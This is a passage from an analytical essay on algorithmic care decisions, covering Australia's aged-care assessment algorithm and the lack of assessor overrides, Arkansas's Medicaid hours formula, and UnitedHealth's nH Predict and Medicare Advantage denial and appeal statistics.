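The department adds that assessors still exercise clinical judgement through the answers they enter and the tests they choose. This is true, but the more judgement the answers require, the more results will vary between assessors, which makes the promised consistency harder to achieve. If the answers require little judgement, the assessor has little influence over the level. A structured form can still produce less variation than a free choice between eight levels, so the department may be right that its system is more consistent. It would need to have pairs of assessors see the same people to find out.

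The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that in April the department also attributed wrong results to what assessors had entered. Some results will certainly be wrong for that reason, but it can't explain a wrong result when the assessor's answers were correct.

### When every answer is accurate and the level is still wrong

In an invented case, Mrs Petrou is 76 and has a rare neurological disease that is getting worse by the month. On the day of the assessment, she can wash if she holds a rail and can walk as far as the gate. Her husband cooks, helps her dress and picks her up when she falls. He is 80 and is due to have heart surgery in six weeks.

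The assessor correctly records all of Mrs Petrou's abilities and notes that her husband currently meets most of her needs. The algorithm gives her level 3. The assessor believes she needs level 5, because her husband won't be able to lift anyone for months after his operation and her own condition will have deteriorated by then. If the form has no question that captures either fact, the rule is poorly suited to her case even though every answer is correct.

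Most of the remaining kinds of review are designed for wrong answers:

| Route | Who starts it | Would it help Mrs Petrou? |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | An assessment delegate, within 42 days | No, because the assessment contains no error |
| Override | The assessor or delegate | No, unless she goes into residential care or a short-term service |
| Reconsideration | Mrs Petrou or her registered supporter, in writing, within 28 days | Doubtful, if the reviewer has to apply the same criteria |
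| Exceptional-circumstances review, expected from January 2027 | Assessors, by referring a case to the department | Perhaps, if her case qualifies |

Reconsideration gives Mrs Petrou a fresh decision. But if the Rules allow only the level the algorithm produces, an official in Canberra who accepts every answer would seem to have no more freedom than the assessor had. The official can check whether the answers were right, but Mrs Petrou needs someone to review the level itself.

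The assessor's only other option is to change the answers. She could record that Mrs Petrou cannot wash even with a rail, or that her husband's help is unreliable, until the algorithm produces level 5.

The department has since added a function for editing completed assessments. This helps an assessor who discovers that she ticked the wrong box, but it also makes it easier to work backwards from a level to the answers that would justify it. An expert quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* called the function inefficient and said it avoided deeper questions about the tool.

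An assessor who enters false answers for Mrs Petrou may be acting out of kindness, but those answers stay in her record. A care worker who reads that she cannot wash may start washing her, and she may lose an ability she still has. At the next assessment, an accurate answer would look like an improvement and might reduce her funding while her disease is progressing.

False answers also make the algorithm look better than it is. Suppose the algorithm would give an unsuitable level to 50 people in every 1,000, and assessors alter the answers for 30 of them to get a suitable one. An auditor who compares levels with needs will find 20 unsuitable levels and put the error rate at 2% instead of 5%. The department says it will monitor outcomes and update the algorithm, but its data will be missing the cases that show what the form leaves out. Letting assessors override the result with a written reason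 would keep those cases in the data.

The other 20 people lose out because their assessors answered honestly. The level someone gets then depends on how willing their assessor is to put inaccurate answers on the form. This inconsistency is worse than the one the department set out to remove, because nobody can see it.

Nobody appears to have measured whether Australian assessors do this, but officials elsewhere have done something similar. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), the economists Camacho and Conover studied a poverty score that Colombia used to decide who qualified for welfare programmes. After local officials learned the formula, an implausible number of households scored just below the cut-off. Those officials may have wanted votes, while an Australian assessor would more likely want to help a client, but the data ends up wrong either way. Publishing the rules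 can make this manipulation easier, but the public needs to see the rules in order to challenge them.

### What complaints can show

HelloCare reported in June 2026 that people had requested 989 reviews of IAT decisions since November, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the previous system. That is about ten times as many per month. People may have been objecting to the new programme as well as the algorithm, so the increase doesn't mean that mistakes rose tenfold.

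The government cites the low rate of review requests as a sign that the tool works. If assessors complete at least 200,000 assessments a year, fewer than 1% of people asked for a review. But people have only 28 days to request one in writing, often without knowing how the answers led to the level. Some in the sector told HelloCare that the low rate might show how hard the process is to use. The count also leaves out people who are too ill to dispute a decision and have nobody to do it for them.

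Requests to the Older Persons Advocacy Network for information and advocacy rose 50% over three months, Hindustan Times reports. Ageing Australia, which represents providers, said it had over 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers earn more when clients have higher levels, so they would be less likely to collect examples of people whose level was too high. The examples are good evidence that some results are wrong, but they can't show what share are wrong.

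Mistakes in priority may do as much harm as mistakes in funding. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that one family complained to the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Anyone who wants a new assessment may also have to wait for it. *Aged care single assessment system*, from the federal audit office (ANAO), reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals. In July, the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the IAT and long waits among the features of the programme that were too often speeding up people's decline.

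### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, began investigating in April and published his report on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. He said that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", according to the local paper Orange City Life. He also doubted that the department understood the legal framework it had created, although the department had restricted the override because of how it read that framework.

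Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct. He described many outcomes as inappropriate, which fits the complaints he received, but his report doesn't establish how often people received a wrong result. His criticisms concern how the department designed, explained and supervised the system, and he called for an independent clinical evaluation.

A royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that wrongly calculated welfare debts, recommended publishing business rules and algorithms, explaining automated decisions in plain language and giving a body the power to audit them. EconoTimes reports that Anderson found the department had not complied with these recommendations. He called the IAT a "technological black box". The internal email from a year earlier had argued the opposite, on the grounds that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm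 if they had it. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

The ombudsman also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the clinical qualifications their role requires, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. This is a problem for both sides, because the department defends the tool by pointing to assessors' clinical judgement, and critics want that judgement to have the final say.

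### What Parliament and the government have changed

On 4 June, Rae announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, which can quickly leave a person unable to move, swallow or breathe unaided. A new rule like this is fast to apply and treats everyone with the diagnosis alike, but it doesn't help Mrs Petrou, who has a different diagnosis.

On 2 July the Senate passed a general remedy, a bill that would let qualified assessors change an outcome, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). HelloCare reports that the bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool and professional judgement each contributed, and would let anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 seek a new assessment. The governing Labor party opposed it. By August the bill had stalled in the House of Representatives, where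 Labor has a majority and had moved to shut down debate, according to Aged Care Insite.

On the day of the Senate vote, Rae promised a government mechanism for human oversight instead (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The government announced more details on 16 October and expects the review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. Anderson welcomed the plan but doubted it would be enough. He recommended a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when an outcome is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department "noted" that recommendation and pointed to its narrower process.

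Override and escalation differ mainly in who makes the decision. With an override, the assessor who visited Mrs Petrou could change her level that afternoon and give a reason. With escalation, the assessor writes up the case and sends it to someone who has never met Mrs Petrou, and it waits in another queue. Escalation does make it easier to treat similar cases alike, since a small central team can compare them. But if the team has to turn down most referrals to protect the budget, assessors will probably stop sending them.

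The Senate committee reviewing Support at Home has made 19 recommendations in an interim report, including a change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment, Head Topics reports. The government has commissioned an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms, due for publication in the first half of 2027, by which time the funding algorithm will have been in use for more than a year.

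### Arkansas did this first

Arkansas had already tried removing discretion from home-care decisions. Its Medicaid programme pays attendants to help disabled and older people who might otherwise need a nursing home. Nurses used to assess each person and decide the weekly hours themselves. In 2016 the state replaced their judgement with an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to assessment questions and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Like the IAT, the algorithm was a fixed rule, and the nurse who asked the questions could not change the result.

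In *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*, Lecher (2018) reported for The Verge that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been receiving 56 hours of help a week. After her new assessment she was to get 32, although her condition had not improved.

Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of a group of recipients that included Bradley Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy. In 2017 the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order in their favour. In 2018 a county judge struck down the rule because the state had not properly notified the public that it was replacing nurses' discretion with a formula. The judgment therefore did not establish that the formula was inaccurate, or that a nurse must always be able to overrule one. Arkansas could adopt another formula if it followed the right procedure.

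The litigation also uncovered mistakes that no nurse could have found by checking her answers, because the answers were accurate and the software had miscalculated. Lecher reports that the software did not account properly for diabetes, and that a separate error in how it handled cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few. An override would have let a nurse restore one client's hours without knowing the cause, but finding the cause took lawyers who had access to the formula and could question its designer under oath.

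Australia's assessors and clients have so far had neither the override nor a formula they can reliably use to recalculate the result. Publishing the formula would help them find faulty calculations. They would still need an override for someone like Mrs Petrou, whose result is wrong even though it was calculated correctly.

### Do overrides improve decisions?

An assessor who can override results can make right results wrong as well as correct wrong ones, so overriding reduces the number of errors only when more than half of the overrides are right. In practice, an assessor can also replace one wrong level with another, which makes that threshold slightly harder to reach.

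The best-known evidence in favour comes from child welfare. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A learned model gave them a risk score for each report. For a time, a technical fault caused some of the model's inputs to be miscalculated, so some scores were too high or too low. The researchers later worked out what those scores should have been. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

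The nurses in the Ohio State experiment did much worse with misleading predictions. Screeners may have done better because they had their own information, such as the caller's account and the family's history, and were handling real cases in a job they knew. In these ways they are more like an assessor on a home visit than a student reading a chart. But the evidence on screeners comes from a fault that happened by chance in one county, and a screener who resists some wrong scores can still follow many others.

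In a later study in the same county, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap in investigation rates between Black and white children. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9%. A smaller gap does not prove that the individual decisions were more accurate.

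Evidence from other fields is less favourable to discretion. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that used a job test to recommend applicants. Managers who more often hired against the recommendation probably thought they had noticed something the test had missed, but on average the workers they hired left sooner.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examined judges who could override an algorithm's advice on pretrial release. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

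If assessors are like those judges, letting all of them override the result would do harm on average, but banning every override would waste the judgement of the best ones. One reason to expect assessors to do better is that they interview the person at home and can learn things the form doesn't cover, such as the date of Mr Petrou's surgery, while a judge may have only a few minutes with a file. But an assessor could also be swayed by a dreadful fall the week before, and she may never learn whether her choice was right, whereas a judge can find out when a defendant misses a court date.

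No study seems to have tested overrides of home-care funding levels, so both sides in Australia are relying on evidence from other kinds of work. The department could have gathered its own evidence by letting assessors override results. Its software already prompts for a reason with every override, so officials would now have a year of recorded disagreements to compare with what happened to each person.

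## How well does review work when an insurer's staff apply a prediction?

A doctor who reviews cases for an American insurer can, at least officially, approve a longer nursing stay than a prediction suggests, whereas an Australian assessor cannot override the algorithm's funding level. But the insurer saves money when the doctor doesn't approve a longer stay, and people suing the largest of these insurers say that its prediction replaced clinical judgement.

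The lawsuit concerns Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half of people on Medicare. Medicare pays each plan a fixed monthly amount per member, however much care the member uses. Traditional Medicare rarely requires prior authorization, which is the insurer's approval before it will pay for care. In Medicare Advantage, 95% of members are in plans that require it for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF.

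### From a hospital bed to an appeal

Suppose Mrs Doyle, who is 79 and lives alone up a flight of stairs, breaks her hip. Her hospital doctor recommends a skilled nursing facility, where she would get nursing and physical therapy until she can manage at home. If her insurer uses naviHealth, a contractor that belongs to UnitedHealth Group, the decision goes roughly like this:

1. The hospital sends naviHealth her diagnosis and other details, online or by phone.
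2. A program compares her with earlier patients and predicts what care she will need and for how long.
3. A case manager, often a nurse or therapist, compares her records with Medicare's coverage criteria and approves the stay or passes the case on.
4. A medical director at the insurer or its contractor decides the cases that the case manager did not approve.
5. If the medical director refuses, Mrs Doyle gets a notice with the reason and her right to appeal.
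6. Mrs Doyle or her doctor can ask the insurer to reconsider. If it upholds the denial or misses the deadline, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer that Medicare hires. Three further levels follow, ending with a federal judge.

The medical director works from a file, so she depends on what the hospital sent. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, says that in April 2022 naviHealth told the staff who took hospitals' calls not to "guide providers" or give them answers to naviHealth's questions. This makes it harder for a hospital to tailor its answers to get an approval, but a discharge nurse who forgets to mention Mrs Doyle's stairs may also get no hint that they matter.

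### Refusing a stay and cutting one short

An insurer can refuse to let Mrs Doyle into a facility, or it can admit her and stop paying before her doctors think she is ready to leave. The prediction has a different role in each decision, although public debate often treats the two as one.

| | Refusing admission | Ending a stay early |
|---|---|---|
| Where the patient is | Usually in hospital | In the nursing facility |
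| What the reviewer decides | Whether she needs this type of facility | Whether she still needs it |
| How a predicted length of stay could matter | Indirectly, by suggesting that a short stay or none will do | Directly, by suggesting a date |
| Who hears the first appeal | The insurer | An outside organisation that works for Medicare |
| What happens during the appeal | She waits for a place | She may have to leave or risk a bill |

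UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), its latest reply to the lawsuit, confirms dates for one case of each kind. The insurer refused Darlene Buckner's admission on 15 November 2023, received her appeal the next day and approved it on the 18th. She entered the facility around the 21st. William Hull's hospital asked for a place on 19 July 2023, and the insurer refused on the 24th. Four days later he was back in hospital. These dates don't show whether the refusal had anything to do with his return.

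Frank Perry entered a facility around 1 May 2023. On 10 May he received notice that his coverage would end, and an appeal overturned that decision on 13 May. A second notice followed on 15 May, and both of his appeals against it failed. A successful appeal against the end of a stay may extend coverage by only a few days, because the insurer can issue another notice, which the patient or spouse must then appeal.

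### What nH Predict predicts

The program in the lawsuit is nH Predict, a learned model. It estimates how long a patient needs care using a database of about six million other patients, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

An estimate like this may be accurate on average but still be a poor reason to send a particular patient home. If 17 days is the median for patients like Mrs Doyle, half of them stayed longer. Some of the reasons she needs longer, such as the stairs, may not be in the data. Past stays also ended for many reasons, including insurers refusing to keep paying, so a model trained on them predicts how long people stayed, which may be less time than they needed.

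The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth let the prediction replace the judgement of patients' doctors. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict helps staff and families plan care, and that medical directors make coverage decisions using Medicare's criteria. Both could be partly true, because a medical director may sign every denial and still give great weight to a predicted date she sees before opening the file.

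The company's own documents don't settle whether the nH Predict algorithm decided admissions. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained a January 2022 presentation. According to its notes, a naviHealth coordinator "completes nH Predict" while the patient is in hospital, to determine the best placement. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, replied that any suggestion in the document that the algorithm decided admissions was an error. The subcommittee could not establish who wrote the notes.

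It also obtained a naviHealth document about a patient who entered a skilled nursing facility in June 2019, before UnitedHealth owned the company. The prediction was 16.6 days, and the patient's lawyer said that naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17. The match could mean that the reviewer simply followed the prediction, but if the prediction was good, a careful reviewer who never saw it might also have chosen day 17. Distinguishing these explanations would require many cases in which patients recovered more slowly than predicted, to see whether their coverage still ended on the predicted day.

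### The alleged 1% target

A case manager who recognises a bad prediction may still have a reason to follow it. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. The health news site STAT first published these claims, and the Senate report repeats them but attributes them to the media. No court has ruled on them.

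If the target applied to each patient, it would leave almost no room for judgement, because 1% of a 17-day stay is about four hours. If it applied to a case manager's average, she would have a little more room. For 30 patients, each predicted to stay 17 days, the total is 510 days, and 1% of that is about five days. Giving Mrs Doyle one extra week would put the case manager over the target unless somebody else left early.

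The formula for errors after review assumed that a reviewer corrects every error she detects, but a target can keep her from doing so. Suppose 100 patients have predictions that are too short, and the case manager recognises 60 of them but extends only 15 stays because she fears for her job. Her detection rate is 60%, yet 85 patients still leave too soon. More training in spotting bad predictions would not help the 45 patients whose predictions she knew were too short but whose stays she did not extend.

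Keeping stays close to the prediction would also make the model look more accurate than it is. If staff send Mrs Doyle home on day 17 because the model predicted 17, the record will show a 17-day stay and the prediction will look perfect. Developers who train a new version on such records would teach it to repeat the old version's predictions. To find out whether 17 days was enough, they would need to know what happened afterwards, such as whether she fell or went back to hospital.

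### Where the Lokken case stands

The lawsuit is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, and other patients and families joined.

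In its answer of 4 September 2026, UnitedHealth Group accepts that Lokken had the fractures, that someone submitted appeals for him, and that it did not cover the services he received after the denial. It denies liability and says it acted in good faith and within the law. It also argues that some plaintiffs did not finish the appeals process before suing. The difficulty of completing an appeal may therefore affect who can bring a claim.

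The judge has dismissed most of the claims, leaving parts of two that concern the insurer's obligations under its coverage agreements with members. The court has not certified a class, so the case so far represents only the named plaintiffs. (Hoff's (2026) *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* reports that members suing Cigna over its batch denials asked a California court on 30 October to certify a class of 3 million.) At a hearing on 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended the plaintiffs' deadline for disclosing their experts to 14 October. Those experts may be the first outsiders to explain in public how nH Predict works. No trial has yet tested the allegation that it overrode clinical judgement, or UnitedHealth's defence that doctors made the decisions.

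### Denials rose as UnitedHealthcare automated

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations gathered more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. It found that UnitedHealthcare denied more and more requests for post-acute care (rehabilitation or nursing after a hospital stay).

| UnitedHealthcare's denial rate | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
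|---|---|---|---|---|
| All post-acute care | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |

Over the same four years, its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4% to 12.6%, while its rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. Anyone who checked only the overall rate, the one insurers had to report, would have missed the change.

UnitedHealthcare was testing two kinds of automation in early 2021. The first, an "auto authorization model", approved some requests by itself and sent the rest to staff. According to the minutes of a committee meeting, tests produced "faster handle times" and more denials, and the extra denials were due to evidence that the original review had missed. A committee voted to tentatively approve the model the following month.

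That explanation may be right, since software that finds a relevant page in a long file can help a reviewer refuse a stay the patient doesn't need. But a reviewer who sees mainly the evidence against a request may also refuse a stay the patient needs. Nurses in the Ohio State experiment similarly shifted their ratings towards misleading predictions. According to the minutes, someone validated the extra denials, but they don't record whether that person was independent of the company.

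The second tool, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, pointed clinicians to evidence in the file. Committee members heard that it cut six to ten minutes from each review; in the earlier examples, the entire check took six minutes. They also heard that the tool was never a valid reason to approve or deny a case, and that the doctor or nurse had to verify the evidence. Saving this time does no harm if reviewers used to spend it searching through scanned pages. But a reviewer who used to read the whole file and now reads only the passages the software points to may miss the physiotherapist's remark about the stairs.

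All three insurers told the subcommittee that their automated systems could only approve requests, and that a physician had to issue any final denial on medical grounds. However, CVS reviewers could see notes showing what the company's predictive tools had recommended. CVS said it did not direct reviewers to read those notes or base decisions on them.

### Why the timing doesn't prove the cause

UnitedHealthcare's denials rose at about the time it introduced automation and handed post-acute care to naviHealth, a contractor with its own staff, questions and procedures as well as an algorithm. Even if the handover caused the whole increase, the algorithm's effect can't be separated from the effects of those other changes using yearly denial rates.

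The pandemic also complicates the comparison. From March 2020, Medicare relaxed some rules for admission to post-acute care, and some insurers suspended prior authorization in places. An insurer that approved nearly everything during the crisis would deny more once it returned to normal, which might explain part of a rise from 2020. But UnitedHealthcare's denial rate was even lower in 2019, before the pandemic, so a return to normal alone would not have raised it to 22.7%.

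Hospitals might also have started requesting stays for patients who needed them less. The subcommittee found no sign that Medicare Advantage members as a whole had become healthier, which makes this explanation less likely, but hospitals could still have changed which patients they requested stays for.

The link between AI and denials is less clear at the other two insurers, CVS and Humana. In April 2021 CVS began using AI to reduce spending on skilled nursing facilities, yet its denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable. It did require approval for many more stays, with requests up 57.5% while membership grew by about 40%. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat the sickest of these patients, rose 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions on how to assess such requests. The subcommittee could not tell how far Humana used automation to deny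 them. So an insurer's denial rate does not always rise when it adopts AI, and a rise can also follow a change in staff training.

Counts of requests can mislead in the same way. In naviHealth's first full year, UnitedHealthcare processed more than four times as many requests for home health care as the year before. The subcommittee took this as a possible sign that the insurer was steering patients away from facilities. UnitedHealthcare replied that it had started requiring approval for home services that hadn't needed it before, and that Medicare had changed the standard payment period from 60 days to 30. The data did not show how many of those patients had first asked for a nursing facility.

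UnitedHealthcare's own test is better evidence than the timing, because it compared reviews done with and without a tool, and the reviews done with the tool ended in denial more often. But that tool was the auto authorization model, not nH Predict. A similar test of nH Predict would give the prediction to some case managers and medical directors and withhold it from others deciding the same kinds of case. NaviHealth introduced a home health programme in Georgia before other markets. If it phased in nH Predict in the same way, the insurer could also compare places that had it with places still waiting. UnitedHealth may well already have the data to do this.

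### What a denial saves the insurer

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations calculated from official figures that in 2022 traditional Medicare paid an average of about $14,650 for a skilled nursing stay and $1,907 for 30 days of home health care. At those prices, an insurer would save roughly $12,700 by sending Mrs Doyle home with visiting nurses. If about 17% of denials are later reversed, as the 2024 figures below imply, the average saving would still be more than $10,500 per denial. The real saving is probably smaller, because insurers negotiate their own prices, handle appeals and pay for any return to hospital.

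If Mrs Doyle's insurer wrongly approves a stay, the unnecessary cost appears in its accounts, but if it wrongly refuses one, most of the cost falls on her, her daughter or the hospital that keeps her for another week. A manager who studies only the insurer's spending will therefore see wrongful approvals much more clearly than wrongful refusals. When CVS tested a predictive model, it used the term "Mistake" approvals and found that a version built to "Maximize Approvals" threatened profits. In 2022 it shelved a plan to require approval less often because it would lose too much in savings.

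Managers can pass this incentive on to reviewers without telling them to deny a case. In a training session in December 2021, Humana stressed to its reviewers that a long-term acute care hospital was a "high-cost intervention", although their job was to judge whether the patient met the medical criteria. A senior medical director had earlier recommended template wording that would help the company "uphold a denial on appeal". If such wording works, fewer appeals will succeed even when the decisions are no better.

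Insurers can also argue that some stays are too long. Nursing facilities earn more from longer stays, and a patient who stays too long may lose strength and independence. Some studies that the subcommittee cites found that Medicare Advantage patients used less post-acute care than other Medicare patients and did as well or better afterwards. Most of that research uses data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealthcare's denials rose. It supports the view that some stays are unnecessary, but it can't show whether reviewers refuse the unnecessary ones.

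### What the Inspector General found

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, gives the best recent figures on skilled nursing admissions. It covers requests from June 2024 at 19 insurers with 29.3 million members, about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrollees, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% of Appealed SNF Admission* (2026).

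These insurers denied 12% of the requests, ranging from 0.4% at one insurer to 23% at another. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. The Inspector General concluded that some patients had been refused care they needed. Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* reports that the average appeal took six days and 17% took ten or more. Even a patient who wins may therefore spend another week in hospital.

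NaviHealth handled half of all requests and denied 14%, compared with 11% for insurers' own staff and 9% for other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97% of them. LeadingAge, whose members lose income when insurers refuse a stay, treats this as evidence that naviHealth's "algorithm or AI tools" get decisions wrong (*New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*).

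The Inspector General's findings don't support that inference. The published summary doesn't mention AI or nH Predict, so it doesn't establish that anyone used either in any of these denials. It compares organisations, which differ in their staff, training and patients as well as their software. Reversals were also very common elsewhere. NaviHealth issued about 58% of the denials, so if patients appealed those as often as they appealed other denials, insurers must have reversed about 92% of the appealed denials that other organisations issued. NaviHealth's software therefore can't be the only reason reversals were so common.

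The report also covers only admissions. LeadingAge says that facilities typically have to send two to four further requests to keep a patient for the rest of her stay, and those aren't in the data. The predicted discharge date matters most for these later requests, so the most quoted figures about naviHealth leave out the decisions that most of the argument over nH Predict is about.

Insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. LeadingAge reports that some insurers thought these patients could return to their nursing home and receive occasional skilled nursing or outpatient therapy there. Others thought that people with severe conditions, including cognitive impairments, could not "meaningfully participate" in daily therapy.

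Either reason could be right for a particular resident. The first reason also shifts costs, because the Medicare plan pays for a skilled stay, while Medicaid or the family often pays for an ordinary nursing home place. Judging the second requires someone to watch the resident attempt therapy. A woman with moderate dementia may follow a therapist's movements well even if she can't remember the session afterwards, and a medical director can't learn that from a diagnosis code.

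### The 820 denials nobody appealed

Out of 1,000 denials, patients appealed 180, and insurers reversed 171 of those, or 95%. Nobody checked the other 820, so the 95% is not an error rate for all denials and does not show that nearly every denial was wrong.

If every reversed denial was wrong and the nine upheld ones were right, the total number of wrong denials depends almost entirely on the 820:

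| Share of the 820 that were wrong | Wrong denials per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 171 |
| 20% | 335 |
| 50% | 581 |
| 95% | 950 |
| 100% | 991 |

The appeal figures are consistent with every row of the table. Choosing the fourth row requires assuming that people who appeal are no different from people who don't, which is unlikely. A hospital doctor is more likely to appeal when she has a strong case, and a patient whose insurer offers home care may accept it because it suits her. Both would make the 820 decisions that weren't appealed wrong less often than the 180 that were.

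But some people with strong cases may not appeal either. Someone with dementia may have no relatives to appeal for them. A family that can pay for a nursing facility may not want to wait for a decision, and one that can't may take the patient home without opening the letter. It is reasonable to expect a lower error rate among the 820 than among the appeals, but nobody can tell from the appeals how much lower.

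An insurer can reverse a decision even when the first reviewer made no mistake. The hospital may have sent a therapy record that she never saw. KFF points out that an insurer may give in to keep the case from going to the independent reviewer, because losing there would hurt the quality ratings that Medicare publishes for each plan. TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests* reports that the Inspector General raised another possibility, that an insurer and its contractor may follow different policies.

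The HHS Office of Inspector General's companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, shows how much overturn rates can vary. Insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation facilities and 36% for long-term acute care hospitals. Patients appealed 31% and 36% of these denials, respectively, compared with 18% for nursing facilities. The extra appeals may have included weaker cases, which would lower the overturn rate even if the first decisions were equally good. Rehabilitation and long-term acute care stays also cost far more than nursing facility stays, so insurers had more reason to defend the denials.

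The plaintiffs in the Lokken case use a more extreme version of the same calculation, alleging that nH Predict has a 90% error rate because patients who appealed won about 90% of the time. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, leaving 9,980 denials untested. When an insurer discourages appeals, the results of the remaining ones become a weaker measure of how often its denials are wrong.

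An insurer could also lower its overturn rate without helping anyone who doesn't appeal. In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to lead to an appeal, with the stated aim of making the correct decision earlier. If such a model worked perfectly and the insurer approved the 171 people who would have won on appeal, it would then issue 829 denials, face nine appeals and lose none of them. Its overturn rate would fall from 95% to zero. Those 171 people would benefit, but the 820 who didn't appeal would still be denied.

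### What a random re-review would add

The direct way to learn about the 820 unappealed denials is to have qualified clinicians decide a random sample of them again. The clinicians should be independent of the insurer and should not see the prediction until they have decided. If they reviewed 200 denials and found 60 wrong, the error rate among the unappealed denials would be about 30%, with a margin of roughly six percentage points. Adding the 171 reversals would put wrong denials at around 42% of the total, and probably between 37% and 47%. Medicare would learn more about the unappealed denials from these 200 reviews than from thousands of further appeals.

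In 2022 the HHS Office of Inspector General published a review of denials from one week of June 2019 at 15 large insurers. Its experts examined a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials and judged 13% to be wrong, according to APTA (2022), the American physical therapists' association. In 2021 patients appealed 11% of Medicare Advantage denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, according to the Medicare Rights Center. The 13% and 80% figures come from different years, but the gap between them is a good reason not to use one in place of the other.

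The 13% figure can't be used for the missing 2024 number because it covered all types of care and predates the rise in post-acute denials. If it did apply to nursing admissions in June 2024, 130 of every 1,000 denials would have been wrong, fewer than the 171 that insurers reversed. So either a larger share of these denials were wrong, or insurers reversed some that had been right under Medicare's rules. A re-review that included appealed cases could show which.

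Review should cover approvals as well as denials. Nobody appeals an approval, so appeals can't be used to find patients who went to a nursing facility but would have recovered better at home. A regulator that looked only for wrong denials could push insurers to approve everything, without learning whether the extra stays helped patients.

To find out what the prediction contributed, the auditors would also need each patient's predicted length of stay and a log of who saw it and when. They could then check whether wrong denials were more common when the predicted stay was short. Without the log, they could count the wrong denials but couldn't trace them to the software, the training or the target.

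The Inspector General plans to examine a sample of case files in depth. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that UnitedHealth published its own audit in November, but that it examined how the company writes its coverage criteria, not how staff apply them. Even if the criteria were faultless, a medical director could still refuse Mrs Doyle after a minute with her file. A sample of only admission requests would also miss patients like Jackie Martin, a patient in the Lokken case. He entered a nursing facility in April 2023 and, according to UnitedHealth Group, never filed an appeal.

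## Who answers for a decision that a person approved?

On her third night in the care home, Mrs Hall falls and breaks her hip. Her record contains a 9% fall-risk score and the name of the nurse who approved it. Her daughter wants to know who is responsible, and the record makes the nurse the obvious candidate.

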